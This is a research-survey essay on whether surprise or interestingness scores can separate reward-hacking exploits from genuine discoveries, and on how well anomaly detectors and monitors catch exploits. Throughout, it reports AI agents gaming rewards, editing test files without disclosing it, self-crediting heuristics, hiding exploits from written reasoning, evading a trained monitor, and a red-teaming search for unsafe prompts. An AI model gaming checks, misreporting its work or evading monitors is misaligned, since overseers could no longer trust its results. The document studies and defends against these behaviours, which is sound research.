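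It is hard to know whether such ratings match what mathematicians value. Gangloff (2026) tested this in *What makes a theorem interesting?* using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some theorems as main results. Gangloff fitted a statistical model to properties of each theorem, including the lengths of its statement, its proof and the chain of earlier results it depended on. Given a marked and an unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the marked one higher 78% of the time. A language model given only the statements did so 76% of the time, and combining the two raised the figure to 81%. Adding how often later proofs used a theorem made almost no difference, so a program could compute the score as soon as it had a proof.

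Mathematicians favoured theorems that differed from earlier ones in the library, but they were less likely to single out a theorem if its statement scored as more surprising under a general language model.

In a harder test, Gangloff had a language model write dull versions of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weakened forms. A language-model judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for guessing. The statistical model reached 62%, but it had used the preceding text in the theorem's file, which the human author had written to lead up to the theorem. Without that text, it scored 33% in a version of the test where guessing would give 21%. An optimizer's new results come with no such text, so the 33% better indicates how well the model would do on them.

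Every theorem in Mathlib also has a checked proof. Gangloff's findings therefore concern which sound results are interesting, whereas someone reviewing an optimizer's results doesn't yet know which of them are sound.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a definition of interestingness that needs no human judge. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he defined data as interesting to an observer who is learning to describe them more briefly, and as no longer interesting when the learning stops. In an earlier version of the definition, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he wrote that an unusually large breakthrough in compression "deserves the name discovery".

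The total description has two parts, the observer's model and whatever the model leaves unexplained:

*L* = *L*(model) + *L*(data | model)

Compression progress = *L*<sub>before</sub> − *L*<sub>after</sub>

We can return to the invented log of 1,000 NetHack games and assume the observer already knows what each agent ate. Using only the overall success rate of 30%, the observer needs about 881 bits to record which games succeeded. Then the observer notices that success is common after eating a yellow mold and very rare otherwise, and with this rule the results take only 413 bits. If stating the rule takes another 100, the total falls from 881 bits to 513, which is 368 bits of progress.

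Television snow scores zero on this measure because no rule shortens its description. The exploit scores 368 bits, as would a legitimate strategy with the same counts. The observer learns something true in both cases, but what it learns from the exploit is a way to trick the test.

Compression progress also can't be measured until the observer has done the learning, but a system that chooses its own problems must decide where to direct its effort beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) raise this objection in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* and study whether past progress predicts future progress. They prove that, in their mathematical setting, the expected gains shrink exponentially as the time since the last breakthrough grows, and the results of experiments on three simple kinds of computer matched. This could help an optimizer decide when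 to abandon a line of search, but it would not help a reviewer judge whether the last breakthrough was an exploit.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, combine learnability with novelty. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one artefact after another. After seeing the first *t*, the observer predicts artefact number *T*, with an error ℓ(*t*, *T*). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

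- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

E stands for the average. The first condition means that an observer who stops learning will find later artefacts harder and harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the history always helps the observer predict them. The observer can be a person or a language model, and Hughes and colleagues stress that the result depends on the choice of observer.

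Snow fails the second condition, because the thousandth frame is as unpredictable after 999 frames as after one. Exploits usually meet it, because a reinforcement-learning agent can only settle on behaviour it has learned, and an observer who had seen a few of the NetHack agent's games could predict the mold, the corpse and the repeated presses of "Enter". Exploits may even have an advantage, since they are often simpler than the intended solution. For example, the StarCraft II agents only had to walk out of a zone, while winning the battle themselves would have required teamwork.

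There are exceptions. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolution to search for a circuit that produced a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Its output was steady enough over the two milliseconds that the test sampled, but an oscilloscope showed the frequency fluctuating rapidly. An observer who watched the output for longer would have found it hard to predict, so a learnability test might have caught this exploit.

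### Asking a language model what is interesting

Many learnable tasks are not worth learning. A household robot could go on forever learning slightly different arrangements of the cutlery. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that every formula for interestingness has failed in a similar way. They suggest using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since it was trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

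OMNI chooses which tasks a reinforcement-learning agent should practise:

1. It measures the agent's learning progress on each task, which is the gap between a recent average of its success rate and a slower-moving one. Tasks with a larger gap get more practice.
2. It tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well, and asks which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
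3. It multiplies the practice weight of every boring task by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three. They added 1,023 tasks that the agent would always fail. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

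| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 |

The language model did nearly as well as a perfect filter. It also worked when the boring tasks were pairs of interesting tasks joined together, or the same task in different words. This is good evidence that a language model can recognize trivial tasks, but none of the boring tasks was an exploit.

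OMNI also judges tasks, not how agents complete them. Reaching the Oracle is an interesting task, and a language model would probably approve it no matter how the agent earned the reward.

In another experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked for success. One task was "Slice the potato with the knife." The code required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced. It did not check that the agent had used the knife, so the implemented objective left out part of the task's purpose even though GPT-4 could presumably interpret the task description correctly.

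In a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes the code for entire new environments. A second check then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive to determine whether it is still interesting. Later work uses language models in open-ended search to invent strategies for competing agents (*Foundation Model Self-Play*, 2025) and to generate training curricula (*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2026).

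Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalize. They argue that something that teaches a person may not teach an AI system, and that a language model may be unable to tell promising directions from dead ends in areas people have not explored. This is a serious objection to using such a model to recognize discoveries, because many discoveries lie in those areas. The AutoDiscovery comparison by Agarwal and colleagues also suggested that ratings of interest may add little to surprise.

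### Would a language model reject an exploit?

A language model that encodes what people want from a game might classify a hallucinated Oracle as a cheat. The direct test would be to give a model full, unlabeled records of known exploits and discoveries and ask whether each one served the task's purpose. The evidence from trained agents is less direct and not encouraging.

The NetHack agent's extra reward came from Llama 2's preferences among game messages. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had never found the hallucination trick. They also report that the researchers suspected the language model's guidance had made their agent a better explorer, so that it reached rarer parts of the game. The model's knowledge may therefore have helped the agent find the exploit. However, Llama 2 was never shown a whole game, so we can't tell from this case how it would have judged one.

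OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent, another of their cases, learned directly from human behaviour by imitating a huge collection of videos of people playing. It was then rewarded for obtaining items. It discovered that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item would appear without being crafted. The agent was rewarded for this even though the item was useless. A version of the agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make basic tools, did not learn this trick. The researchers attributed this to a stronger habit of crafting properly. If they are right, human examples protect against an exploit when they concentrate on the correct method, and general familiarity with human play is not enough.

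### When the score becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, which Zhang and colleagues cite, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For instance, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce many solutions that differ only superficially.

**Eurisko**, Lenat's successor to AM, could invent new heuristics as well as new concepts. It gave each one a Worth between 0 and 1,000 that changed with experience. One of the first heuristics it invented, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat recalls being excited but unable to see what made it so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

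This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

Eurisko also found loopholes that Lenat was happy to keep. He used it to design fleets for a science-fiction wargame, and it won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledges that such finds were loopholes in the rules with little relevance to real naval design, but he wanted to win the tournament. Both the fleet and H59 benefited from a quirk in how their success was counted, but only the fleet did something Lenat wanted.

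*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes **ACES**, a method designed to generate difficult and varied programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle for a chosen combination of skills, such as recursion and geometry, and another labels the skills the puzzle requires. An archive stores the puzzles by skill combination, and they serve as examples for writing more.

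In early experiments, the first model wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, even though the puzzles did not require them. The labelling model accepted these descriptions. The false labels were rare combinations, so ACES chose these puzzles especially often as examples, and the misleading descriptions spread. (Dharna and colleagues say the false claims were in code comments.) Pourcel and colleagues fixed the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without telling it which skills had been requested. They also measured diversity in ways that the search had not used, which would show whether an archive's variety existed only in its labels.

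They point out a possible exploit of their difficulty score too. A solver model attempts each puzzle 50 times, and if a share *s* of the attempts succeeds, the puzzle scores

difficulty = 100 × (1 − *s*),

unless *s* is zero, in which case ACES discards it. A "puzzle" that ignored the answer and accepted it at random one time in 50 would survive about 64% of the time, usually with a score in the high nineties. It would count as very hard but solvable, and there would be nothing to solve. Pourcel and colleagues had not seen this happen.

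**Rainbow Teaming** (Samvelyan et al., 2024) searches for varied prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. The paper compared two ways of deciding which prompts to keep. One favored prompts whose answers a safety classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. It produced more successes than the other method according to that classifier, but fewer according to GPT-4, which had played no part in the scoring. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search had found prompts so strange that they confused the classifier as well as the target model, and the classifier began to label safe answers unsafe.

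The alternative was to have a language model compare the answers to a new and an old prompt and pick the more harmful one. The model judged each pair twice, in both orders, to reduce any bias from the answers' positions. Samvelyan and colleagues adopted this method, which kept improving the archive after the classifier's score had reached its maximum. On a sample of 100 prompts, the classifier had agreed with people 78% of the time, while people had agreed with each other 83% of the time. So a judge can look almost as reliable as a human on a sample and still fail when a search optimizes against it. The comparison method resisted this exploit, but it also depends on a model's judgment, and Pourcel and colleagues warn that an optimizer can exploit any kind of AI feedback.

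Another option is to use the score as an entry requirement and reward something else. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents proposed training methods to make a language model less sycophantic or less inclined to seek power. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 rated how surprising each proposal was, and only those rated above 60 were used for training. The search still ranked these methods by their measured results. The winning methods were considerably more novel than those from a search without the filter, and they scored better on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking.

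The agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, using one step each time, so they still had some incentive to make a proposal sound surprising. Once a proposal had passed, surprise brought no further benefit, so they had less to gain from exploiting the rating than in ACES. But the filter would have passed an unfamiliar method that exploited the sycophancy test as easily as one that worked.

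## How well do anomaly scores catch known exploits?

Another way to test whether surprise can expose exploits is to check whether known exploits get higher *anomaly scores* than honest work. An anomaly score measures how far a behaviour departs from a trusted or usual set of behaviours. These scores have caught many exploits, but their accuracy varies greatly between tasks. The most accurate detectors of 2026 were instead trained on labelled examples of exploits, so we can learn little about surprise from their success.

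### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned the idea into a benchmark. They trained reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Each agent received one of nine flawed substitutes for the reward the researchers cared about (the "true reward"). In five of the nine cases, agents with larger neural networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

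In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged a car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks left the car stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then kept their speed, so the average rose, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

Such jumps come with little warning. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could pick out the bad policies without access to the true reward. (A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions.) The program receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. It scores an unknown policy in three steps:

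1. It runs the unknown policy in the simulator and pauses at regular intervals.
2. At each pause, it compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the possible actions in that situation.
3. It combines the differences from the whole run into one score, using either their mean or their range.

The comparison uses one of two standard distances between probability distributions *P* and *Q*:

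Hellinger(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ (√*P* − √*Q*)²

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also defines Bayesian surprise. Suppose that on one day of the epidemic the trusted policy has a 10% chance of tightening restrictions and otherwise leaves them alone, while the unknown policy has a 90% chance of tightening them. The Hellinger distance is then 0.4. If the policies differ this much on ten days out of 200 and agree on the rest, the mean distance is only 0.02, but the range is 0.4.

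Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on traffic and COVID policies. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
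| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and no detector was best on every task. In the COVID task, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than agents with smaller ones. A difference in timing affects only some days, which may be why the range worked so much better than the mean on this task.

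The samples are very small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, which gives only 21 pairs, so ranking one pair the other way would change the result by almost five points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). In the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824, the same score a program would get by flagging all ten policies.

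This detector does measure unusualness, because it compares behavior with what the trusted policy would do and uses no examples of exploits. Someone considers the intended purpose only once, when approving the trusted policy.

### Adding the true objective

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, worked on a larger scale. They collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated walking robots and grid mazes, and applied six detectors:

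| Detector | What raises the alarm | Uses the true objective? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The ratio of reward to true performance leaves its normal range | Yes | 0.846 |
| Proxy optimization | Reward and true performance stop rising and falling together | Yes | 0.811 |
| Reward tampering | The reward's statistics are outliers | No | 0.734 |
| Objective misalignment | The sequence of actions is improbable | No | 0.794 |
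| Exploitation patterns | The score is far outside the usual range | No | 0.774 |
| Wireheading | A process interferes with the code that calculates the reward | No | 0.829 |

The fourth detector is a surprise measure in the strict sense. It learns from normal episodes how probable each action is after the previous two, then calculates perplexity:

perplexity = 2<sup>average surprisal per action, in bits</sup>

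Averaging makes behaviours of different lengths comparable. A 200-move game with 400 bits has a perplexity of 4, the same as a 20-move game with 40 bits. The detector flags an episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the normal mean.

Together, the six detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, who found exploits in 21.3% of them. At those rates, the detectors would catch about 375 of the 459 exploits and raise about 103 false alarms. Shihab and colleagues counted any of the other 13,091 episodes as an exploit if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and don't use those episodes to measure accuracy.

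The full system uses both unusualness and knowledge of the true objective, and the knowledge seems to matter more. Removing either detector that uses the true objective lowered the overall F1 from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any other detector left it at 0.787 or higher. Three general-purpose anomaly detectors learned what normal episodes look like without access to the true objective, and their F1 scores were between 0.653 and 0.696.

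I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers. A classifier trained on the experts' labels scored only 0.600, worse than the anomaly detectors that had no examples of exploits. This is strange, and the paper doesn't explain it. The paper also reports two different AUROCs for the full system, 80.8% and 86.3%. The larger limitation, which Shihab and colleagues point out, is that the system needs a well-defined true objective. A designer who can calculate true performance in every episode could usually reward it directly.

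### Outliers inside a reward model

There is a general reason to expect exploits to be unusual. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimization pushes a language model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to train its evaluator. The evaluator's scores are least reliable for these outputs, so they can depend mostly on surface features such as length or a flattering tone.

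In the usual training method, the evaluator is a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each answer into a compact internal code, and used that code to look for outliers. Its *Cluster Separation Index* groups the answers of the model in training and measures the distance from the centre of each group to the nearest answer from before reinforcement learning. The index jumps when a batch of outliers appears, so it can be used to detect that a training run has gone wrong, but it doesn't score individual answers.

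A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), scores each answer by its Mahalanobis distance from the earlier ones:

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − μ)]

Here *x* is the answer's internal code, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes for answers from before reinforcement learning. The formula measures how far *x* is from the mean, relative to how much those earlier codes vary in each direction. If they vary by one unit in one direction and by five in another, a five-unit shift counts as 5 in the first direction but 1 in the second.

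Answers that GPT-4 had labelled as exploits were consistently outliers, while the other answers stayed close to the earlier ones. Neither score uses labelled exploits, so both measure unusualness, and this is the most encouraging evidence that exploits can be more unusual than legitimate work. But GPT-4 looked for common patterns of exploitation, so an exploit it did not recognize would have counted as a normal answer. The method also depends on InfoRM's particular internal representation. And a better reply to an everyday question looks much like a good ordinary reply, so this setting offers few chances for discoveries that an outlier score would wrongly flag.

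### Comparing attempts at the same task

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark that covers 54 kinds of exploit by coding agents, in ten categories that include tampering with tests and degrading the quality of a solution. The researchers generated the examples with the coding agent Claude Code, and people verified them. In the contrastive version of the test, a language model examines a set of attempts together and has to find the exploits among them, so the other attempts in the set serve as the baseline for usual behaviour.

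This only partly resembles a surprise measure. An exploit may stand out because the other attempts look different, but the language model has also learned in training what cheating on tests looks like. The comparison would also mislead if most attempts shared one exploit, because the honest attempt would then stand out instead.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents a separate method, also called TRACE, that uses a more specific sign of exploits, which is how little reasoning effort a model needs to earn its reward. The method assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. Grouping a dataset's examples by this score also revealed loopholes that nobody had labelled. However, an elegant shortcut to a correct answer would also need little effort, so a low score doesn't always indicate an exploit.

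### Detectors that have learned what exploits look like

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small neural network on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents solving command-line tasks. The network learned to place records close together if they had the same labels for whether the agent earned the reward, whether it used an exploit, and whether its prompt told it to use one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate the records with exploits from the rest.

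On 442 test records, the classifier had an AUROC of 96.5%, against 95.1% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 90.6% of the exploits, while GPT-5.4 caught 71.3%. It also cost roughly 10,000 times less per record. The classifier was highly accurate, but it measures resemblance to labelled exploits. The agents also produced those exploits because they had been told to cheat. Another model then rewrote the agents' messages to hide that instruction, and Belenky and colleagues discarded a third of the rewritten records because traces of it remained.

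Much of the classifier's skill came from reading what the agents wrote about their plans. On a larger test set, removing that text and leaving only commands and their output reduced its AUROC from 94.7% to 62.1%. A new version trained without the text reached 76.3%, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught fewer than a quarter of the exploits. The commands evidently contain more information than this small network could extract, since Terminal-Wrench reports an AUROC of 95.4% for GPT-5.4 on records without the agents' messages.

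Belenky and colleagues had first hoped to find kinds of exploit without defining categories by hand. They grouped the records by similarity, had a language model name the groups, and used the names as extra labels in another round of training. The groups barely matched the exploit labels, scoring 0.054 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, November 2026) describes a monitor that uses a model's internal states and was built before the model had learned to cheat. The researchers started with GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never exploited three known weaknesses in a set of programming tests. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write about 1,000 sample solutions, of which some used an exploit, some considered but rejected one, and some never mentioned one. They ran these samples through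 GPT-OSS-20B and trained the monitor to recognize the internal states that went with adopting an exploit. They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned through reinforcement learning to use the exploits often.

The monitor scored each token (a word or piece of a word) and flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. Among 553 responses, it flagged every labelled exploit and 14 responses labelled honest. This shows that a detector can be ready before a model begins to misbehave. However, the monitor had learned from samples of the same three exploits that appeared in the test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also call the 0.7 rule exploratory, and the people who designed the instructions for the samples had already read some of the later model's responses.

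The researchers trained a second version without exploit labels. It grouped internal states by similarity, and a language model named the groups from excerpts of text. The groups separated mathematical reasoning from thoughts about the evaluator and from writing an exploit. On average, responses moved towards the groups associated with exploits before the first passage labelled as an exploit. This version is closer to what a reviewer would need to detect unfamiliar exploits, but the researchers have not tested it as a monitor.

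### Honest work that looks strange

Scoring behaviour by how unusual it is can lead to two opposite errors. One is flagging honest work because it is different. *Riverraid*, which Pan and colleagues did not include in their detection test, shows how this could happen. They rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew more skilfully, shot less and survived longer, which also earned them more points because they passed more checkpoints. Some other agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran on.

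A small, clumsy trusted policy would have flown differently from both groups, and might have been as far from the skilful agents as from those that used the bug. Something similar may have happened in the traffic task that used speed in place of journey time, where the mean-based detectors did little better than guessing. The trusted policy there was a network with a single layer of four units, so competent driving could easily have differed from its behaviour as much as stopping on the ramp did.

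The learned detectors make this error too, but their false alarms tend to involve honest work that contains talk of cheating. GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 out of 1 to Terminal-Wrench records of agents that had been told to cheat but had not used an exploit, compared with 0.05 for agents that had never been told to. Ten of the 14 false alarms from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor contained passages that a language-model judge had marked as exploit-related. In several, the model considered an exploit and then dropped it.

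None of these tests includes labelled discoveries. The honest examples are mostly ordinary successes and failures, so a low false-alarm rate on them does not measure how often a detector would flag a discovery like Move 37. A detector that used strong human play as its trusted policy would have flagged that move.

### Exploits that have become normal

The opposite error is to miss an exploit because it is common. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied how exploits become common when AI agents learn from one another's code. They trained small models with reinforcement learning until the models cheated on programming tests. One model's most common exploit was to add a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. The researchers then gave other agents some of that model's passing solutions to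 earlier tasks as examples.

When given ten such examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed exploits in 84.9% of its own submissions, compared with 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. A second trick, ending the test program early with a signal of success, spread less. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looked like reusable test equipment, while the early exit looked unrelated to the task.

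In a further experiment, each agent learned from the one before it, so only the first had contact with the original cheater. On hard tasks the exploit sometimes persisted, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early exit became more common along the chain. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for such growth. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the share of exploits among the passing submissions at step *t*, and this share is small, then

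*x*<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ *R* *x*<sub>t</sub>, with *R* = *k*θ<sub>1</sub>/*u*<sub>0</sub>

where *k* is the number of examples each agent receives, θ<sub>1</sub> is the chance that it adopts an exploit when one of them contains it, and *u*<sub>0</sub> is its success rate when none does. With five examples, a 12% chance of adoption and a 30% success rate, *R* is 2 and the share doubles at each step. If the agents succeed 80% of the time, *R* is 0.75 and the exploit dies out, because honest solutions crowd it out of the examples.

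Hu and colleagues did not run an anomaly detector, but one trained on past submissions would give the exploit a lower anomaly score as it became more common, just as a model trained on past NetHack games would for the hallucinated Oracle. If the exploit appeared in one of 1,000 submissions, its surprisal would be about 10 bits. At 84.9% of submissions, its share in the Claude Opus 4.7 experiment, its surprisal would be 0.24 bits, while a submission without it would score 2.7 bits. The detector would therefore rank the honest submissions as more suspicious than the cheating ones.

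Learned detectors have the advantage here because they recognize familiar exploits. But the cues they rely on can disappear as the exploit spreads or the optimizer adapts. Along the Gemini chains, the code acquired more frequent and more persuasive comments justifying the early exit. Belenky and colleagues' classifier depended on written reasoning, but two of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained left the exploit out of theirs, or presented it as legitimate, in nearly all cases. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a model directly to lower their monitor's score, known exploits eventually stopped setting off the original alarm.

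An exploit can also look normal from the start. When Belenky and colleagues gave their network only the commands, the exploits it missed consisted mainly of listing, opening and searching files, as honest work does.

### Judging the act or the outcome

Every accuracy figure depends on what the researchers counted as an exploit. They can use *act-based* labels, which indicate whether the agent did something forbidden, such as editing the tests, or *outcome-based* labels, which indicate whether the result fails the intended purpose.

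Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, shows that a run can be labeled an exploit even when the agent's solution is correct. The study gave eight language models nine programming problems with defective tests, which rejected some valid solutions or contained wrong answers. Its act-based rule counted a run as an exploit if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed a test file. Agents changed test files in 95 of 1,440 runs across the four main versions of the experiment. Checking programs that did not rely on the defective tests found that in 70 of these runs the agent had also submitted a correct solution. In ten, a wrong solution passed because of the edit. The other 15 were either wrong solutions that still failed or unresolved cases.

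A detector that flagged only those 95 runs would have 100% precision by the act-based rule, but between 11% and 26% by outcome, depending on how the 15 unclear cases are counted. The choice of rule also changes how common exploits appear to be. In the baseline version, 85 of 360 runs (23.6%) were exploits by the act-based rule. Leaving out the 30 edits that came with correct solutions reduces this to 15.3%.

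Gomez chose the act-based rule partly because it is unambiguous and can be fixed in advance. The rule also flags test edits that judging by outcome would miss. Users would rarely have known about these edits, because agents mentioned them in their submitted answer in only three of the 95 runs. Judging by outcome also has some support, since many of these agents had noticed a real defect and their solutions were right. Whether such a run is an exploit depends on whether the designers intended the agent to leave the tests alone or only to produce a correct program. As with the tokamak controller, they may not have decided this before they see the result.

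The other studies drew the line in different places:

| Study | What counted as an exploit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Low true reward compared with other policies, as judged by one author | Outcome |
| *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | A common pattern of exploitation, as recognized by GPT-4 | Act |
| Belenky and colleagues | A reward that the agent obtained through an exploit | Both |
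| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Code for a known exploit in the final answer, whether or not it worked | Act |
| Hu and colleagues | Code for a known exploit that passed the ordinary tests but failed stricter ones | Both |

Some of the 14 false alarms in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test come from their labeling rule, which ignored the reasoning and searched only the final answer for certain pieces of code. In one response, the reasoning contained a plan to use an exploit, but the model ran out of space before submitting anything. In another, the final answer contained a patch to the test report, but the stored label was "honest". A different rule would have counted these as correct detections.

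Combining act and outcome gives cleaner labels, but only for exploits that somebody has already listed. Hu and colleagues' rule covers three exploits. Some of their models also learned to hardcode the answers to test cases, and these submissions passed the stricter tests because those tests used the same inputs. The rule doesn't label these submissions as exploits, so a detector that flagged them would be counted as wrong.

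## Can a surprise score separate exploits from discoveries even in principle?

The detection experiments worked when exploits left different records from legitimate work. If an exploit and a discovery leave the same record, both get the same surprise score, so no such score can always tell exploits from discoveries. A score might still do better than chance, but nobody seems to have tested this.

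### Two gaits with one record

Suppose an engineer wants a legged robot to cross a warehouse quickly. An evolutionary algorithm designs the robot's gait in a simulator, and the implemented objective is speed across the simulated floor. A foot slips if its sideways push, divided by its downward push, exceeds the floor's coefficient of friction, which the simulator sets at 0.9. After many generations, the algorithm finds a low, lunging gait that is twice as fast as any earlier one and needs a coefficient of at least 0.8 to avoid slipping.

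The simulator's log is identical whether the real floor is rubber or polished concrete. If the floor is rubber, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot crosses it at record speed and the gait is a discovery. If it is polished concrete, with a coefficient of 0.5, the robot's feet slide out from under it and the gait is an exploit of the simulator's unrealistic friction.

The sceptical argument generalizes from this pair:

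1. A surprise score is a function of three inputs: the recorded behaviour, the expectation model and the implemented objective.
2. A function gives equal outputs for equal inputs.
3. Whether a result is an exploit or a discovery depends on the intended purpose, and so it can depend on a fact outside all three inputs, such as the friction of a real floor.
4. An exploit and a discovery can therefore have equal inputs and equal scores.
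5. Any rule that classifies results by this score alone puts both in the same class, so it gets one of them wrong.

If the expectation model gave the gait a probability of 1 in 1,000, its surprisal is about 10 bits on either floor. Novelty distance, Bayesian surprise and compression progress are also the same on both floors.

The argument applies equally to a human expert who reads only the simulator's log, so it does not show a weakness specific to surprise. It stops applying once someone supplies the missing fact, the real floor's friction, as a fourth input, because a program then only has to compare two numbers.

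Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a more general result. They distinguish the true reward of a state *s* from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A corruption function *C* connects the two:

*R*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) = *C*<sub>s</sub>(*R*<sub>true</sub>(*s*))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every world has a mirror world, in which the true reward is 1 − *R*<sub>true</sub>(*s*) and the corruption function is *C*<sub>s</sub>(1 − *x*). The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, even though a state worth 0.9 in one is worth 0.1 in the other. An agent that does well in one world does correspondingly badly in its mirror. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

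They illustrate this with a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might treat that reward as suspect and bake cakes instead, but its records don't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

The proof allows every possible corruption function, including many that no engineer would consider realistic. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that observed reward then has no connection to true reward. Their theorem does not establish how well a detector could do under realistic assumptions, but it shows that a detector needs either some assumption about how scoring can fail or richer data.

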